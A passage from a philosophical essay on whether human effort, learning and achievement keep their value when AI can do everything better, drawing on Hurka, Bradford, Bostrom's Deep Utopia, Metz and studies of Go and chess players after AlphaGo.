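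He measures the value of both with a simple model, which he admits is artificial. Suppose Clara, a mathematician, proves a theorem from two lemmas and proves each lemma from two simpler results. She has achieved seven goals. Each goal counts for one unit, plus one more for every goal she achieved as a means to it. The four simple results are worth 1 each, the two lemmas 3 each and the theorem 7, so the total is 4 + 6 + 7 = 17. Seven unrelated results would be worth only 7. The added structure also makes the task harder, because it gives Clara more places to go wrong. If she proves both lemmas but can't finish, she loses the theorem's 7 units and keeps 10.

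Now suppose an AI could prove the theorem at once. If Clara proves it herself, her total is still 17, because it depends only on what she does. If she asks for the AI's proof instead, she achieves very little. But Hurka scores knowledge in the same way, with explanations in place of means, so she could still earn 17 units of knowledge by studying the proof until she sees how each part supports the next. She therefore needn't lose any understanding by relying on the AI, but she wouldn't have made the proof herself. Hurka's model gives no reason to think that making a proof is worth more than understanding it, though it does imply that doing both is better than doing only one.

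Hurka finds another good in playing a game for its own sake. He thinks that if something is good, loving it for what makes it good is also good. So if Clara chooses the theorem because she loves hard problems, her work is better than the work of someone who solves it only for the salary. If nobody needed a salary, there would presumably be more people like Clara.

Hurka therefore disagrees with Aristotle, who held that when an activity aims at a product, the product is better than the activity. Premise 3 takes Aristotle's view further. Hurka offers games as a counterexample. A ball in a hole is worthless, so any value in a round of golf must come from playing it. A defender of premise 3 could reply that golf is good for its results, which include pleasure and exercise. But an AI could supply those with a pill, and a golfer who would rather play than take the pill must think golf offers something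 more.

John Tasioulas, in his half of *Games and the Good*, agrees that games have value but argues that their primary good is play, not achievement. On this view, a golfer who enjoys the game but never breaks 120 may still get most of golf's value. Play would survive superintelligence even more easily than achievement would. But the value of play is a weaker defense of growth, because people can enjoy playing all their lives without getting better.

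### Bradford on effort

The American philosopher Gwen Bradford developed a fuller theory in *Achievement* (2015). Summarising it in *Featured Philosop-her*, Bradford (2016) defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes a product. The competence requirement excludes winning the lottery but allows some luck, as in the discovery of penicillin. The product need not be valuable. Finishing a marathon is an achievement, even though being on the far side of the finishing line is not good in itself. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying a pair of shoes is an achievement for a man with one arm.

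Bradford explains the value of achievements through perfectionism, the theory that it is good to exercise the capacities most characteristic of human beings. Philosophers have usually focused on reason, and Bradford adds the will. Difficult tasks exercise the will because they take effort, and doing them competently exercises reason. Nomy Arpaly, reviewing the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that exercising both together is worth more than exercising each separately. Clara couldn't get the value of her proof by scrubbing floors for a year and then solving a few easy puzzles.

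Clara's proof easily meets Bradford's conditions. How fast an AI could have found it is irrelevant, just as a car's speed is irrelevant to a marathon.

Learning fits the theory even better than performing does. Bradford says that learning to drive is an achievement, but everyday driving is not. Arpaly adds that writing a dissertation has a value that would be missing if someone gained the same knowledge from a magic pill. So the violinist who practises for ten years gets something that the overnight edit can't give her. This replies directly to premise 3 by explaining what is good about growth apart from the skill it produces. But that doesn't mean she should refuse the edit. With the skill installed, she could start on music that would otherwise have been beyond her, and that music might be as hard for her as the scales would have been.

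The emphasis on effort also implies, awkwardly, that growing more skilled can make a person's work less of an achievement, as when Clara at sixty does in a morning what took her a year at twenty-five. Arpaly imagines a similar case, in which a poet writes superb short poems in effortless bursts of inspiration. Bradford could call the poems achievements because most writers would find them hard, but on her theory the value comes from actually exercising the will, which this poet doesn't do. *Not Always Worth the Effort* criticises Bradford's view for concentrating too narrowly on the will, and proposes that an achievement is an activity that fully exercises any of a range of human capacities. Hurka's model avoids the problem too, because the proof has the same structure however easily it comes.

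Bradford accepts that washing all one's clothes on a washboard would be an achievement, but she thinks people have little reason to do it because they have better achievements to pursue and obligations to meet. Still, she notes that people bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better, and she takes this as a sign that we value difficulty for its own sake. An AI that took over people's obligations would remove one reason not to use the washboard, but the theorem would still be a better use of Clara's time.

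### A cure and a puzzle about a cure

Many people will feel that a real achievement must produce something worthwhile or meet a real need, as well as being difficult. Suppose Priya spends fifteen years finding a cure for a disease that kills children. Tom spends fifteen years finding a cure for a disease that an AI wiped out long ago, and he deliberately avoids looking up the answer. Their work is equally hard and competent, but hardly anyone would admire them equally.

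Hurka wouldn't either. Priya's work is better as a means, since it saves lives, and he argues that this also makes it better in itself. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who spends his life trying to preserve Venice. If Venice survives after his death because of what he did, his life's work was better than if the city had been destroyed. Similarly, Hurka thinks we should admire Nelson Mandela more than the chess champion Garry Kasparov.

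People in Suits's utopia could go through all the procedures of farming or medicine. Hurka accepts that their work would lack the extra value of actually feeding or curing anyone, because pressing a button would produce food and cure disease. A perfect world can't contain the good of producing something good that would not otherwise exist. He still thinks such a world could be better on the whole than any world in which people's work is useful.

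Premise 3 is therefore partly true. A benevolent AI would remove part of the value of Priya's work, including some of its final value. The more extreme view, that Tom has achieved nothing of value, is harder to accept, because it would apply equally to marathon runners and chess champions. A more plausible criticism is that fifteen years is too long to spend on a puzzle. Hurka's model can't settle that, because it provides no way to weigh the difficulty of an achievement against the years of life it takes.

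Clara's position depends on whether the AI has already proved her theorem. If it hasn't, her proof gives mathematicians something they didn't have, although they could have got it by asking the AI. She is like the swimmer who reaches the drowning child a moment before somebody else would have. If the AI published a proof years ago, she is in the same position as Tom.

Priya also differs from Tom in her motives. Like Yudkowsky's cancer researcher, she wants the disease gone, so if the AI cured it, she couldn't simply continue her project as a game. She would have to start caring about the difficulty for its own sake, which she may never have done. Suits's utopians turned their ancestors' jobs into games partly by doing them for different reasons. A doctor who went into medicine because she liked hard diagnoses could make this change more easily than one who went into it for the patients, though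 the second would have more reason to be pleased by the cure.

### The achievement gap

In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) also make usefulness central to their argument about present-day work. They assess an achievement by the value of its output, the person's causal contribution, how much effort or time it took her, and how voluntary her work was. They don't require the output to be valuable, since winning at the board game Go can count, but they think a more valuable output makes an achievement greater.

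Automation can reduce everything on this list except voluntariness. If a machine completely replaces a worker, she can't achieve anything in her old job. If she stays on to maintain the machine, she is like a member of a band's road crew, who makes the concert possible but doesn't play in it. A warehouse worker who walks a route chosen by an algorithm does the tiring work but not the planning. Even people who design and supervise machines may achieve less, since a machine can do things they didn't foresee. AlphaGo, a program that mastered Go, found strategies that surprised its own programmers. Danaher and Nyholm call the result an "achievement gap", the reverse of a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and it is unclear whom to blame.

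*Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to them, shares their concern about automation but traces the idea of a "gap" to several conceptual ambiguities. *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (2025) separates the claim that automation may close off some achievements from the claim that it may leave workers with fewer chances to achieve things overall. Against the second claim, it describes situations in which automation would improve workers' chances. For example, a biologist whose software takes over routine measurements might have more time for difficult questions. But that works only while people can answer some questions better than machines. If premise 1 were true, there would be no such questions, and the pessimists would be right about useful work.

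Danaher and Nyholm suggest that employers could compensate by giving workers more autonomy and better company, or by having people add a human touch, such as carving designs on machine-made furniture. People could also learn to take more pride in what a team achieves. The remedy that would matter most under a superintelligence is to look for achievement outside work, in sport, art and hobbies, though Danaher and Nyholm warn that machines could create achievement gaps there too. Whether that happens depends on what makes an achievement good. An AI that paints can make people's pictures less useful without making them any easier to paint. Human chess after computers offers some evidence on whether people find that difficulty enough.

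### Cyborgs and virtual worlds

In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) welcomes the end of paid work because he thinks such work is bad for most people most of the time. He again worries about automation outside the economy, which he thinks can block achievement, distract and manipulate people, and turn them into passive recipients of whatever machines provide. He compares two responses. In a "cyborg utopia", people merge with machines so that they still matter in the real world. In a "virtual utopia", they leave the real world to the machines and spend their time inventing games and exploring virtual realities. He makes a detailed case for each but prefers the virtual one, partly because the cyborg one carries practical and ethical risks.

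The cyborg utopia would keep Priya's kind of achievement within reach by making people nearly as capable as the machines. But if the AI's abilities kept growing, people would have to add more and more machinery to keep up. If an implant did all the hard parts of finding a cure, it is unclear how much its owner would have achieved, and on Bradford's theory it might be very little.

The virtual utopia is close to Suits's. It superficially resembles Nozick's experience machine, except that people in it really play chess against each other and really win, whereas a person in Nozick's tank only seems to. Danaher goes further and argues that much of what we call virtual is real. That is plausible for games, friendships and theorems, so the virtual utopia has room for Clara and Tom. It is not plausible for cures, and so there is no room for Priya, because a simulated hospital has no patients unless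 someone makes minds that can suffer.

### When help is one request away

Clara will have an AI within reach the whole time she works, and she could end her search by asking it a single question. Yudkowsky worried that such an easy way out makes a challenge feel less real, but "real" could mean either difficult or necessary. The theorem is as difficult as ever for someone who uses only her own head and a pencil. The AI makes that work unnecessary, since she can get the proof without it. Golfers have always been in the same position, because they could carry the ball to the hole instead of hitting it with a club.

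People who want an obstacle that nobody has chosen may be hard to satisfy. In one of Suits's stories, two retired generals, Ivan and Abdul, cheat at every game because they despise artificial rules. They conclude that the only game left for them is a fight to the finish, and they agree to begin it the next morning. Suits's Grasshopper points out that even this agreement is a rule, because either general could win more easily by attacking before dawn.

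A golfer has no use for a ball in a hole, so she is hardly tempted to put it there by hand. Clara, however, wants to know whether her theorem is true, and after six bad months she will be strongly tempted to ask the AI. Resisting that temptation takes willpower, but it doesn't make the proof a greater achievement on Bradford's theory. The extra value comes from exercising will and reason together on one task, and resisting the temptation is a different task from proving the theorem. Danaher and Nyholm also deny that people can earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder.

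Suits could say that a ban on hints isn't arbitrary. He thought that where a game's rules set limits affects its quality, and that setting them well is the designer's skill. The ban is a good rule if Clara can probably prove the theorem within a year, but a bad one if the proof would take her two centuries.

She could also tell the AI not to reveal the proof for five years, whatever she says later. If it kept its word, and she couldn't get the proof from anyone else, her own work would be the only way to have it sooner. But while she is happy to work without help, the commitment makes no difference, because she wouldn't have asked. If she comes to regret it and would much rather have the proof, she is working because she has to, like the farmer who can't afford a harvester, and is no longer playing. The commitment is most useful when she still wants to finish the project herself but would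 otherwise ask for the proof in a moment of weakness and soon regret it.

It also doesn't make anyone else need her proof. Her project remains what Bostrom calls an artificial purpose, a goal she has taken on to have something to strive for. To make her work useful in the way Priya's was, the AI would have to refuse everyone, just as everyone in Suits's utopia lost the computers' help when the computers disappeared. That would create a real need, but the burden would fall on people who never agreed to it.

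A group of adults could avoid part of this problem by moving to an island where nobody is allowed to ask the AI for help. Their carpentry would be useful there, and they would all have accepted the risks. But they would still have to decide what to do if one of their children fell seriously ill.

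## Bostrom's solved world, where even learning is unnecessary

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom describes a future in which medicine can do anything the laws of nature allow, so nobody would have to worry about a sick child. He asks what people there would still have reason to do. He takes away their jobs, then their errands and hobbies, and finally their reasons to study, and looks at what is left at each stage.

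### From technological maturity to deep redundancy

Bostrom begins with technological maturity, when a civilisation has nearly as much control over nature as any could ever have. Because such a civilisation might still be at war or under a tyrant, he also assumes that people have learned to govern themselves well, and calls the result a solved world. In the 2024 Clearer Thinking podcast interview *The path to utopia*, he says he deliberately left out how to get there, including how to make AIs do what people intend and how to stop people from using them to oppress each other. He thinks somebody should ask what comes afterwards.

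Even a solved world would leave some wishes unmet. If two billionaires both want to own the world's longest yacht, no amount of economic growth can satisfy them both. The same limit applies to every kind of rank.

Machines in a solved world do nearly all paid work better and more cheaply than people, so hardly anyone has a job. Bostrom calls this shallow redundancy. Rising wealth hasn't produced it so far. John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that people would become four to eight times richer and would scarcely need to work, but Bostrom estimates that they work only about 25 per cent less. They spent most of the gains, often to keep up with neighbours who were also spending more. People in a solved world may be just as greedy, but that won't keep them in work if employers have no use for them.

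A few jobs might survive because customers want a human being to do them. Bostrom gives priests, prostitutes and politicians as examples in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025). But if customers care only that the worker is conscious, a conscious machine could take these jobs too.

Bostrom considers the loss of jobs a fairly superficial problem. The AI Philosopher's *Nick Bostrom's AI Utopia Sounds Like Hell to Me* quotes him as saying that young children, and retired people with money and good health, often have good lives without working. He went further in 2025, when he said "The goal is full unemployment," according to Futurism's *Philosopher's Groan*. He thinks people would need a culture that taught them to enjoy things like art, nature, sport and conversation. People would still learn a good deal in that culture. Schools could stop preparing children for jobs, but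 anyone who wanted to play the cello would still have to practise.

Under deep redundancy, people don't need to practise either, because technology can directly supply whatever they used to get from their hobbies. Bostrom compares practical necessities, such as earning the rent and brushing one's teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts in shape. He wonders whether people would turn into "contented pleasure blobs" if they didn't have to do anything. The comparison is a little too gloomy, because interests can also give a person's life structure. A birdwatcher gets up at five in the morning although nothing forces her to, but many people have never had to find out whether they have interests that strong.

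### Shopping, exercise and parenting

Bostrom considers how deep redundancy would affect ordinary activities. According to Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, he finds that many things people consider valuable in themselves get much of their value from being useful, and lose their appeal when a person's contribution no longer helps.

Shopping is an easy case. An AI that knew a woman's tastes well enough could have a coat waiting for her that she liked better than any she would have found. She would no longer need to search for one, but she could still spend the afternoon in town with her sister. The two of them might find it hard to take an interest in coats when a better one was already hanging at home, so they would probably just go to lunch. She might still choose her sister's birthday present herself, because her sister would care who had chosen it.

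Exercise divides in a similar way. Hammerton mentions Bostrom's idea of tiny robots that condition people's bodies while they sleep. The robots could completely replace an hour on a treadmill for somebody who runs only to stay healthy, but not a game of tennis, because waking up fit isn't the same as playing. Many people say they love running, and they could find out whether they do once they no longer needed to run for their health.

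Parenting is a harder case because the child's interests matter as well as the parent's. Arena Magazine describes an AI nanny that responds perfectly to a child's feelings and even has flaws of the right kind. If the child would be better off with the nanny, her father may be depriving her of something each hour he insists on looking after her himself.

Bostrom told Bi that relationships are nevertheless among the more plausible places to find purpose at technological maturity. He thinks something valuable might be lost even if a robot replaced a mother and was so like her that nobody noticed, because a different person would be playing the mother's part and the child would be wrong about who was putting her to bed. This is a good reason not to replace a mother whom a five-year-old already loves, but a weaker reason to let parents raise a newborn, who has hardly any relationship to continue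 and could form her first attachment to the nanny.

Parents could leave the four-in-the-morning wakings to the nanny and do the rest themselves. But parenting alone could not fill the lives Bostrom imagines. Someone who lived for 1,000 years and spent 25 of them raising children would still have 97.5 per cent of her life to fill.

### Installing a language overnight

AI seems less likely to make learning unnecessary than shopping, because an AI could write a perfect Russian grammar without teaching anybody Russian. Bi says that an AI may soon be able to produce a better interview about Bostrom's book than he and Bostrom could, but that he would still have to read the book slowly to understand it. Bostrom replies that technology could eventually remove this need as well, and his book includes a five-page handout on the prospects for editing knowledge into the brain.

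Suppose Mei wants to read Chekhov in Russian. In Bostrom's account, a machine that installed the language would have to do four things:

1. Read the present state of her synapses, the connections between her nerve cells. There may be trillions of them.
2. Interpret what those synapses encode.
3. Work out which changes would add Russian without damaging what she already knows or altering her personality too much.
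4. Physically make the changes.

The middle steps are probably the hardest to imagine. The machine couldn't just copy the relevant part of a Russian speaker's brain, because two brains don't store a language in the same pattern of connections. Mei's new vocabulary might have to share cells with her Mandarin and her memories of her grandmother. The work would also have to be precise. If installing Russian meant changing a billion synapses in eight hours of sleep, the machine would change about 35,000 a second, and an error rate of one in a million would still leave her with a thousand faulty connections.

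Bostrom says this is a task for "mature superintelligence". He thinks that until then, reading, thinking, talking and meditating will remain the best ways to control in any detail what goes on in one's brain. Premise 1 would therefore come true in stages. An AI could cure diseases and write novels long before it could make anyone wiser, and learning would be among the last human activities to become unnecessary.

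Whether Mei would wake up as the same person depends on what she has installed. Many philosophers, following John Locke, think that a person survives as long as her later memories and character are suitably connected to her earlier ones. Installing twenty thousand Russian words wouldn't disrupt those connections. She wouldn't remember learning the words, but hardly anyone remembers learning their first language, and that doesn't make them speak it any worse.

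Bi also mentions the experience of becoming a good parent, which is much harder to add to a person. An experienced mother has learned facts about fevers, but she has also become more patient and cares about different things. Installing only the facts would leave out much of what she had learned, but if the machine also installed the patience and new priorities, Mei's friends might hardly recognise her in the morning. Making the machine more powerful wouldn't remove this dilemma, because the change in character is part of what Mei asked for.

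Raising a child would change Mei just as much, and nobody says that parents have ceased to exist. But parents change over years, and they can resist some of the changes as they happen. The machine could imitate this by making a small edit each night and asking her every Sunday whether to continue. Mei would then have roughly as much control over her development as a student has, without having to study.

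Students often discover what they want to learn by starting to learn something else, and even careful editing would miss this effect of doing the homework. After three years of Russian, Mei might have lost interest in Chekhov and fallen in love with Georgian folk songs. The machine would instead give her what she wanted at the beginning. It could predict her change of mind and install Georgian, but she hasn't asked for Georgian and doesn't yet know why she would want it.

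Bostrom sees a reason not to learn everything at once. If people live for many centuries, he told Bi, ignorance might become scarce, and they might save an unsolved mystery for a special occasion, like a rare bottle of champagne. This assumes that people can't create more ignorance, but Smith, writing about the same book, says that brain editing would let people forget skills as easily as they acquired them. Mei could have a detective story removed from her memory and read it again without knowing who did it. She would also have to lose her memories of talking about it, and if she did this often enough, she would keep learning without increasing what she knows.

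### From pleasure to golf

Bostrom is optimistic about life in a solved world anyway. He defends this view by starting with the simplest good and adding others for readers who want more.

The first layer is pleasure. Bostrom thinks people dismiss it too quickly because they picture a drug addict on a dirty mattress, and that they might change their minds if they could sample what a mature technology would offer. He suggests that pleasure "might ultimately be the most important single thing".

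He then adds what he calls experience texture, which means taking pleasure *in* something, such as a beautiful landscape or an important truth. He points out that some traditional ideas of heaven consist of little more than the blessed taking pleasure in contemplating God. Astral Codex Ten explains that utopians who couldn't appreciate great art could have their brains altered to make them as sensitive as a critic like Harold Bloom.

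The third layer is activity that people enjoy for its own sake. Bostrom's example, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, is drinking tea. Someone may exhaust Shakespeare after a few decades of study, but her 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, may be as good as the one she drank a century earlier.

None of these three layers gives anyone a reason to grow, since a person could enjoy them all for a thousand years without learning anything. Pleasure doesn't require growth, the machine can install good taste, and the tea is a good example because it never has to get better.

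Artificial purposes make growth necessary again. Bostrom's example is golf, and like Suits he notices that the player's goal has to include a limit on how she achieves it. Utopians could likewise decide to cross an ocean or learn Russian without technological shortcuts. They would then have to develop the skills themselves, and an AI could design challenges to suit them.

In the Astral Codex Ten review, Scott Alexander doubts that sport would survive. Success in weightlifting depends on a person's biology and training. If scientists fully understood both, a computer could predict exactly how much each lifter would lift in a year's time. Those with the best genes would compete to follow the perfect programme, and one of them would lose the gold medal because he missed a session to go to his mother's funeral. That does sound dull to watch, but it is a problem for competitions, and most people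 who practise something don't compete. A pianist who knows she will be able to play a sonata by June still has to practise until June, and the certainty might encourage her.

Bostrom has since predicted, in Raskin's *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, that machines will surpass all human skills and that "we might all be like children again". He adds that people could get help inventing their games but would have to play them themselves. The comparison is attractive but leaves out the fact that children play partly because they are growing up, and that they soon tire of games that have become too easy.

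### Tasks nobody else can do

Some people will find golf a poor substitute for a task that needs doing. Bostrom answers them with a final layer of purposes, which come from other people and shared traditions. In his simplest example, A wants B's wishes to come true, and B wants A to do a certain thing himself. A then has a real purpose that he can't hand to a machine.

Suppose Omar's daughter wants him to sing at her wedding. An AI could sing far better, but she wants her father to do it. Clearer Thinking's host similarly says that a couple would be disappointed by a wedding speech the speaker got from an AI without any effort, even if it was very good. Bostrom gives several reasons why an AI can't replace a person in some tasks, at any level of technology. Someone may want a particular person to do the task. A tradition may require its members to take part, so that robots performing the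 rituals wouldn't continue it. And the beauty or significance of an act may depend on who did it and why, as it often does in art. In each case, who does the task is part of the result, so premise 1 is false of that result.

Bostrom also suggests people could create such purposes deliberately, by arranging to be happier if a friend does something. Alexander finds this gimmicky, and imagines one person pledging to be sad unless another climbs Everest. He prefers natural cases, such as playing in a tournament that one's community cares about.

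His suspicion is reasonable, because people in a solved world can edit their own desires. If a pledge makes a man sad, his friend could avoid the climb by asking him to remove the sadness. Omar could ask his daughter to stop wanting the song, but that would hurt her, because she doesn't see the wish as a fault. So this kind of purpose seems real when the other person would want to keep the wish even if nobody needed a purpose. Alexander's example of a grandmother who hoped her descendants would remember her is stronger, because she is dead and nobody can ask her to change her mind. But philosophers disagree about whether the wishes of the dead give the living any reason to act.

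Most of these tasks don't require growth either. Omar could have a trained voice installed the night before the wedding and still be the one who sang. Growth is impossible to delegate only when another person wants the growth itself or a tradition requires it. His daughter might want him to take lessons because she would be touched that he had bothered. Rabbinic Judaism treats the study of Torah as a duty in itself, so a man who woke up with the Talmud in his head would know it without having done the studying. This is probably the best reason to learn slowly in a world where nobody has to, and it depends on people continuing to ask it of one another.

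Religion might not provide such reasons for long. Alexander worries that a superintelligence could find out which religion, if any, is true. If the answer were atheism, religious duties would lose their basis, and if it were a particular faith, going to church might feel like a bureaucratic chore. Part of this worry is exaggerated, since many secular Jews celebrate Passover as a family tradition without believing that God parted the sea.

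Bostrom thinks that utopians would notice many gentler reasons for action, which he calls quiet values, such as honouring one's ancestors and giving one's life a beautiful shape. People overlook these values now because disease and injustice are so much more urgent, just as sunlight hides the stars by day. Bostrom says that if those problems were gone, it would be right to give the quiet values more weight.

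It isn't clear why small reasons would deserve more weight once larger ones are gone. A candle looks brighter when someone turns off the lamp, but it gives no more light. A solved world might contain only small reasons for doing anything. Bostrom could reply that a small reason is enough when no larger one competes with it. That is true of deciding how to spend an afternoon, but it doesn't show that a thousand years of such afternoons would make a meaningful life.

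In Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Robin Hanson instead complains that Bostrom asks how people much like himself would want to live, when the far future will probably contain creatures with very different values. He notes that Bostrom says little about honour, conquest or having countless descendants, which earlier cultures prized. Some of these would be hard to provide in any utopia. For example, a benevolent AI wouldn't supply the real victims needed by a conqueror who enjoys the misery of those he defeats.

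### Metz and the firefighter without fires

Bostrom tests his optimism against the work of Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher in South Africa. Metz's *Meaning in Life* (2013) takes as models people such as Nelson Mandela, Albert Einstein and Pablo Picasso, who used their reason on matters of fundamental importance to human beings and achieved something by it. According to Hammerton, Bostrom reads Metz as requiring a person to be oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value. If machines make all human effort redundant, people can't produce value, so their lives lack one of the main ingredients of meaning.

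Bostrom replies that people could still orient themselves towards the good by loving and appreciating it. They would have better opportunities to do this than we do, since a solved world would contain more good things to love. He asks why that isn't enough.

Loving the good is sometimes enough for a good deal of meaning. An old woman who can no longer leave her bed may do nothing for anybody, yet delight in her grandchildren and wish everyone well, and few of us would call her life meaningless. But loving the good usually includes being ready to act for it. A man who adored justice but never helped a wronged neighbour wouldn't really love it. Utopians can't be faulted for this, because nobody needs their help. They are like firefighters in a town that never has a fire, who may be as brave as any others. Still, it seems natural to say that a firefighter who saved ten people had a more meaningful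 career, and Metz can explain this more easily than Bostrom can.

But Bostrom may concede too much to Metz. If Omar's song is worth something to his daughter and only he can sing it, he produces value by singing it. Tasks that nobody can delegate therefore satisfy Metz's requirement on a small scale. A solved world does take away the chance to produce value like Mandela's, but very few people have that chance now.

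Bostrom also offers his own theory, which he calls meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose. Roughly, a purpose gives meaning to someone's life if it takes up much of that life and she has strong reasons for it that come from outside her everyday existence. Serving God is the clearest example. Golf could take up just as much time, but the golfer's reasons are too closely tied to her own enjoyment. On this theory, a person can have a meaningful life without producing anything good. Hammerton finds the theory plausible but objects that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals, so a reader who already agrees with Metz has little reason to switch.

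### How much pleasure makes up for lost meaning?

Hammerton's complaint that Bostrom never shows how pleasure could make up for lost meaning is serious, because different ways of weighing the two lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a present life scores 5 for pleasure and 6 for meaning, while a utopian life scores 20 for pleasure and 1 for meaning. If the value of a life is the sum of the two, the utopian life is better by 21 to 11, and pleasure does make up for the lost meaning, as Bostrom suggests. If the value is their product, because pleasure is worth little in a life with little meaning, the present life is better by 30 to 20, though a utopian life with a pleasure score above 30 would overtake it. If a life needs a meaning score of at least 3 to be good at all, Bostrom's suggestion is wrong, because no amount of pleasure could make the utopian life good.

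Letting people try the pleasure first wouldn't settle the question, because their approval might be worth no more than that of Yudkowsky's heroin addict.

Bostrom can also defend a solved world without a formula. He told Clearer Thinking that getting rid of all the bad things in human and animal life might be reason enough to want one, even before counting the positive values. Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* reports that he made a similar argument in 2026, saying that people now alive could expect to live longer if someone develops advanced AI, even if it is quite risky.

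These are strong reasons to prefer a solved world to the present one, if those are the only alternatives. But people could instead use AI to abolish leukaemia and choose not to install languages in one another's heads. To decide whether to take that further step, they would have to know how much meaning they would lose and how much that loss matters.

### Is meaning tied to work?

Agatonović (2025) argues that Bostrom's thought experiment goes wrong earlier, because Bostrom overlooks how work is intrinsically connected to the meaning and values of human life. Work has traditionally been a way for people to realise themselves, and Agatonović warns that a world of autonomous machines could leave humanity enslaved by its own ideas.

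The strength of this objection depends on what Agatonović means by work. If he means paid employment, Bostrom's children and pensioners are good counterexamples, since their lives plainly have meaning. If he means any sustained effort to develop one's abilities and make something with them, he may well be right that a good life needs it, but people in a solved world could still do it, as Mei would if she spent ten years on Russian. His objection is strongest if work means effort that other people depend on, because deep redundancy eliminates nearly all of that. But then his view is close to Metz's, and the same question about the woman in bed applies to it.

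The AI Philosopher objects to Bostrom's examples. Children can play all day because adults work to feed them, and their parents expect them to take their turn later. Someone who lives off others and never contributes is a freeloader, and people may be meant to provide value to one another. This explains why idleness is often shameful now, but it doesn't show that idleness would be shameful in a solved world. A freeloader wrongs the people who have to do his share of the work, and in a solved world nobody would have to do it. But if the machines are conscious and dislike the work, people would be living off them, which is a much more serious problem than a lack of purpose.

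Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, denies that people need to be useful in this way. In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), he says it is probably a mistake to think a task is meaningless just because an AI could do it better. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He may spend a day trying to get better at a video game or cycle up a mountain faster, and it hardly matters to him that somebody else is much better. He expects people will still be able to devote years to very difficult projects, much as they now do research or found companies, even if an AI could do better and nobody pays them. He also thinks meaning comes mostly from human relationships, which brings him close to Bostrom's last layer.

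Amodei is right that being outdone doesn't make an activity worthless, but his examples are hobbies whose results nobody else needed, and research is very different. A scientist can easily bear having a more talented colleague while there is plenty for both of them to discover, but she would find it harder if the colleague had already discovered everything.

Harvey Lederman describes a dread of something like this in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*. He doesn't much care whether machines take over all work in two years or two hundred. He is troubled that worthwhile discoveries are scarce, and he thinks of the mathematicians who make them as explorers like Amundsen and Scott. Nobody can be the first to prove a theorem that a machine has already proved, whereas Amodei's legs will get just as strong from cycling up a mountain that thousands of people have climbed before him.

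## Chess, mathematics and classrooms, where machines already do better

Lederman worries about machines that make every discovery first. Chess players have lived with a stronger machine since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and programmers, pupils and mathematicians are now getting used to one too. Their experience bears on whether people keep improving at something a machine does better, and whether they still think it is worth doing. The answers could differ, since a professional may keep improving at a job she no longer cares about, and an amateur may love a game for years without improving.

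### Go before and after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of it than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. KataGo, a program stronger than any human, found the best move in each position and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one she chose. Her score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move would have given her a 55 per cent chance and her own gave her 52, she scores 97.

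The scores of Go players' moves hardly changed in the 66 years before AlphaGo, then rose sharply. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the first move outside a familiar sequence scored about 0.61 points less than other moves, on average. Afterwards, these moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which nearly closed the gap.

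Shin and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that players simply memorised the machine's moves. The roughly 60 per cent of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although by move 21 almost every game differs from all earlier ones. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the machine's best line.

A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the programs caused the improvement. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, provide better evidence. They didn't improve significantly, while players with access did, according to *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024).

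Players' style may have changed less than the quality of their play. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. Professionals now tolerate more of this interdependence than they did in the 1980s, but the increase began around 2008, well before AlphaGo. They also still make more mistakes as fights accumulate, while the best programs mostly don't. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 human games played since 1600 and found that AI had only a modest, brief effect on the choice of opening moves. This is compatible with the other results, because players could begin their games much as before and play the next fifty moves better.

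Chess players have improved more gradually. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found fairly steady progress over four decades, with no clear jump when programs based on neural networks arrived in the late 2010s. Weaker players gained from machines much earlier. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used records of more than 20,000 players to study the chess computers of the 1970s and 1980s, which gave people an opponent when no human one was available. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Song Yao, 2026) estimates the gain at roughly 11 rating points a year, mostly among lower-rated players. Someone who gained 11 points could expect to score about 51.6 per cent against her former self, so one year's effect was small but could add up.

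### Why the players carry on

In the records that Beheim used, the number of Go players grew exponentially after 1945, and more than half of the games date from after 2007. The records cover only high-level games, so they don't show how many amateurs play. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, players were sad when AlphaGo won, but most soon became enthusiastic about its new style, and the publicity attracted newcomers. Some children still give up much of their childhood to become chess grandmasters, even though any laptop can play at that level. Bobby Fischer became the youngest grandmaster in 1958, at 15 and a half, and his record lasted until 1991. By 2002 the record was 12 years and 7 months, and it has since fallen to 12 years and 4 months.

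Lee Sedol reacted in both ways. In 2016 he said that AlphaGo had made him realise he must study Go more, a remark quoted by Shin and colleagues. When he retired three years later, he told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player, there would still be an entity he couldn't defeat. This is close to the despair of Gay, the girl in Williamson's story who gives up the violin because the humanoids play better. But Lee had been the best in the world, a position almost no other player has had to lose. His case suggests that people who play to be the best may stop, but it is weak evidence about other players.

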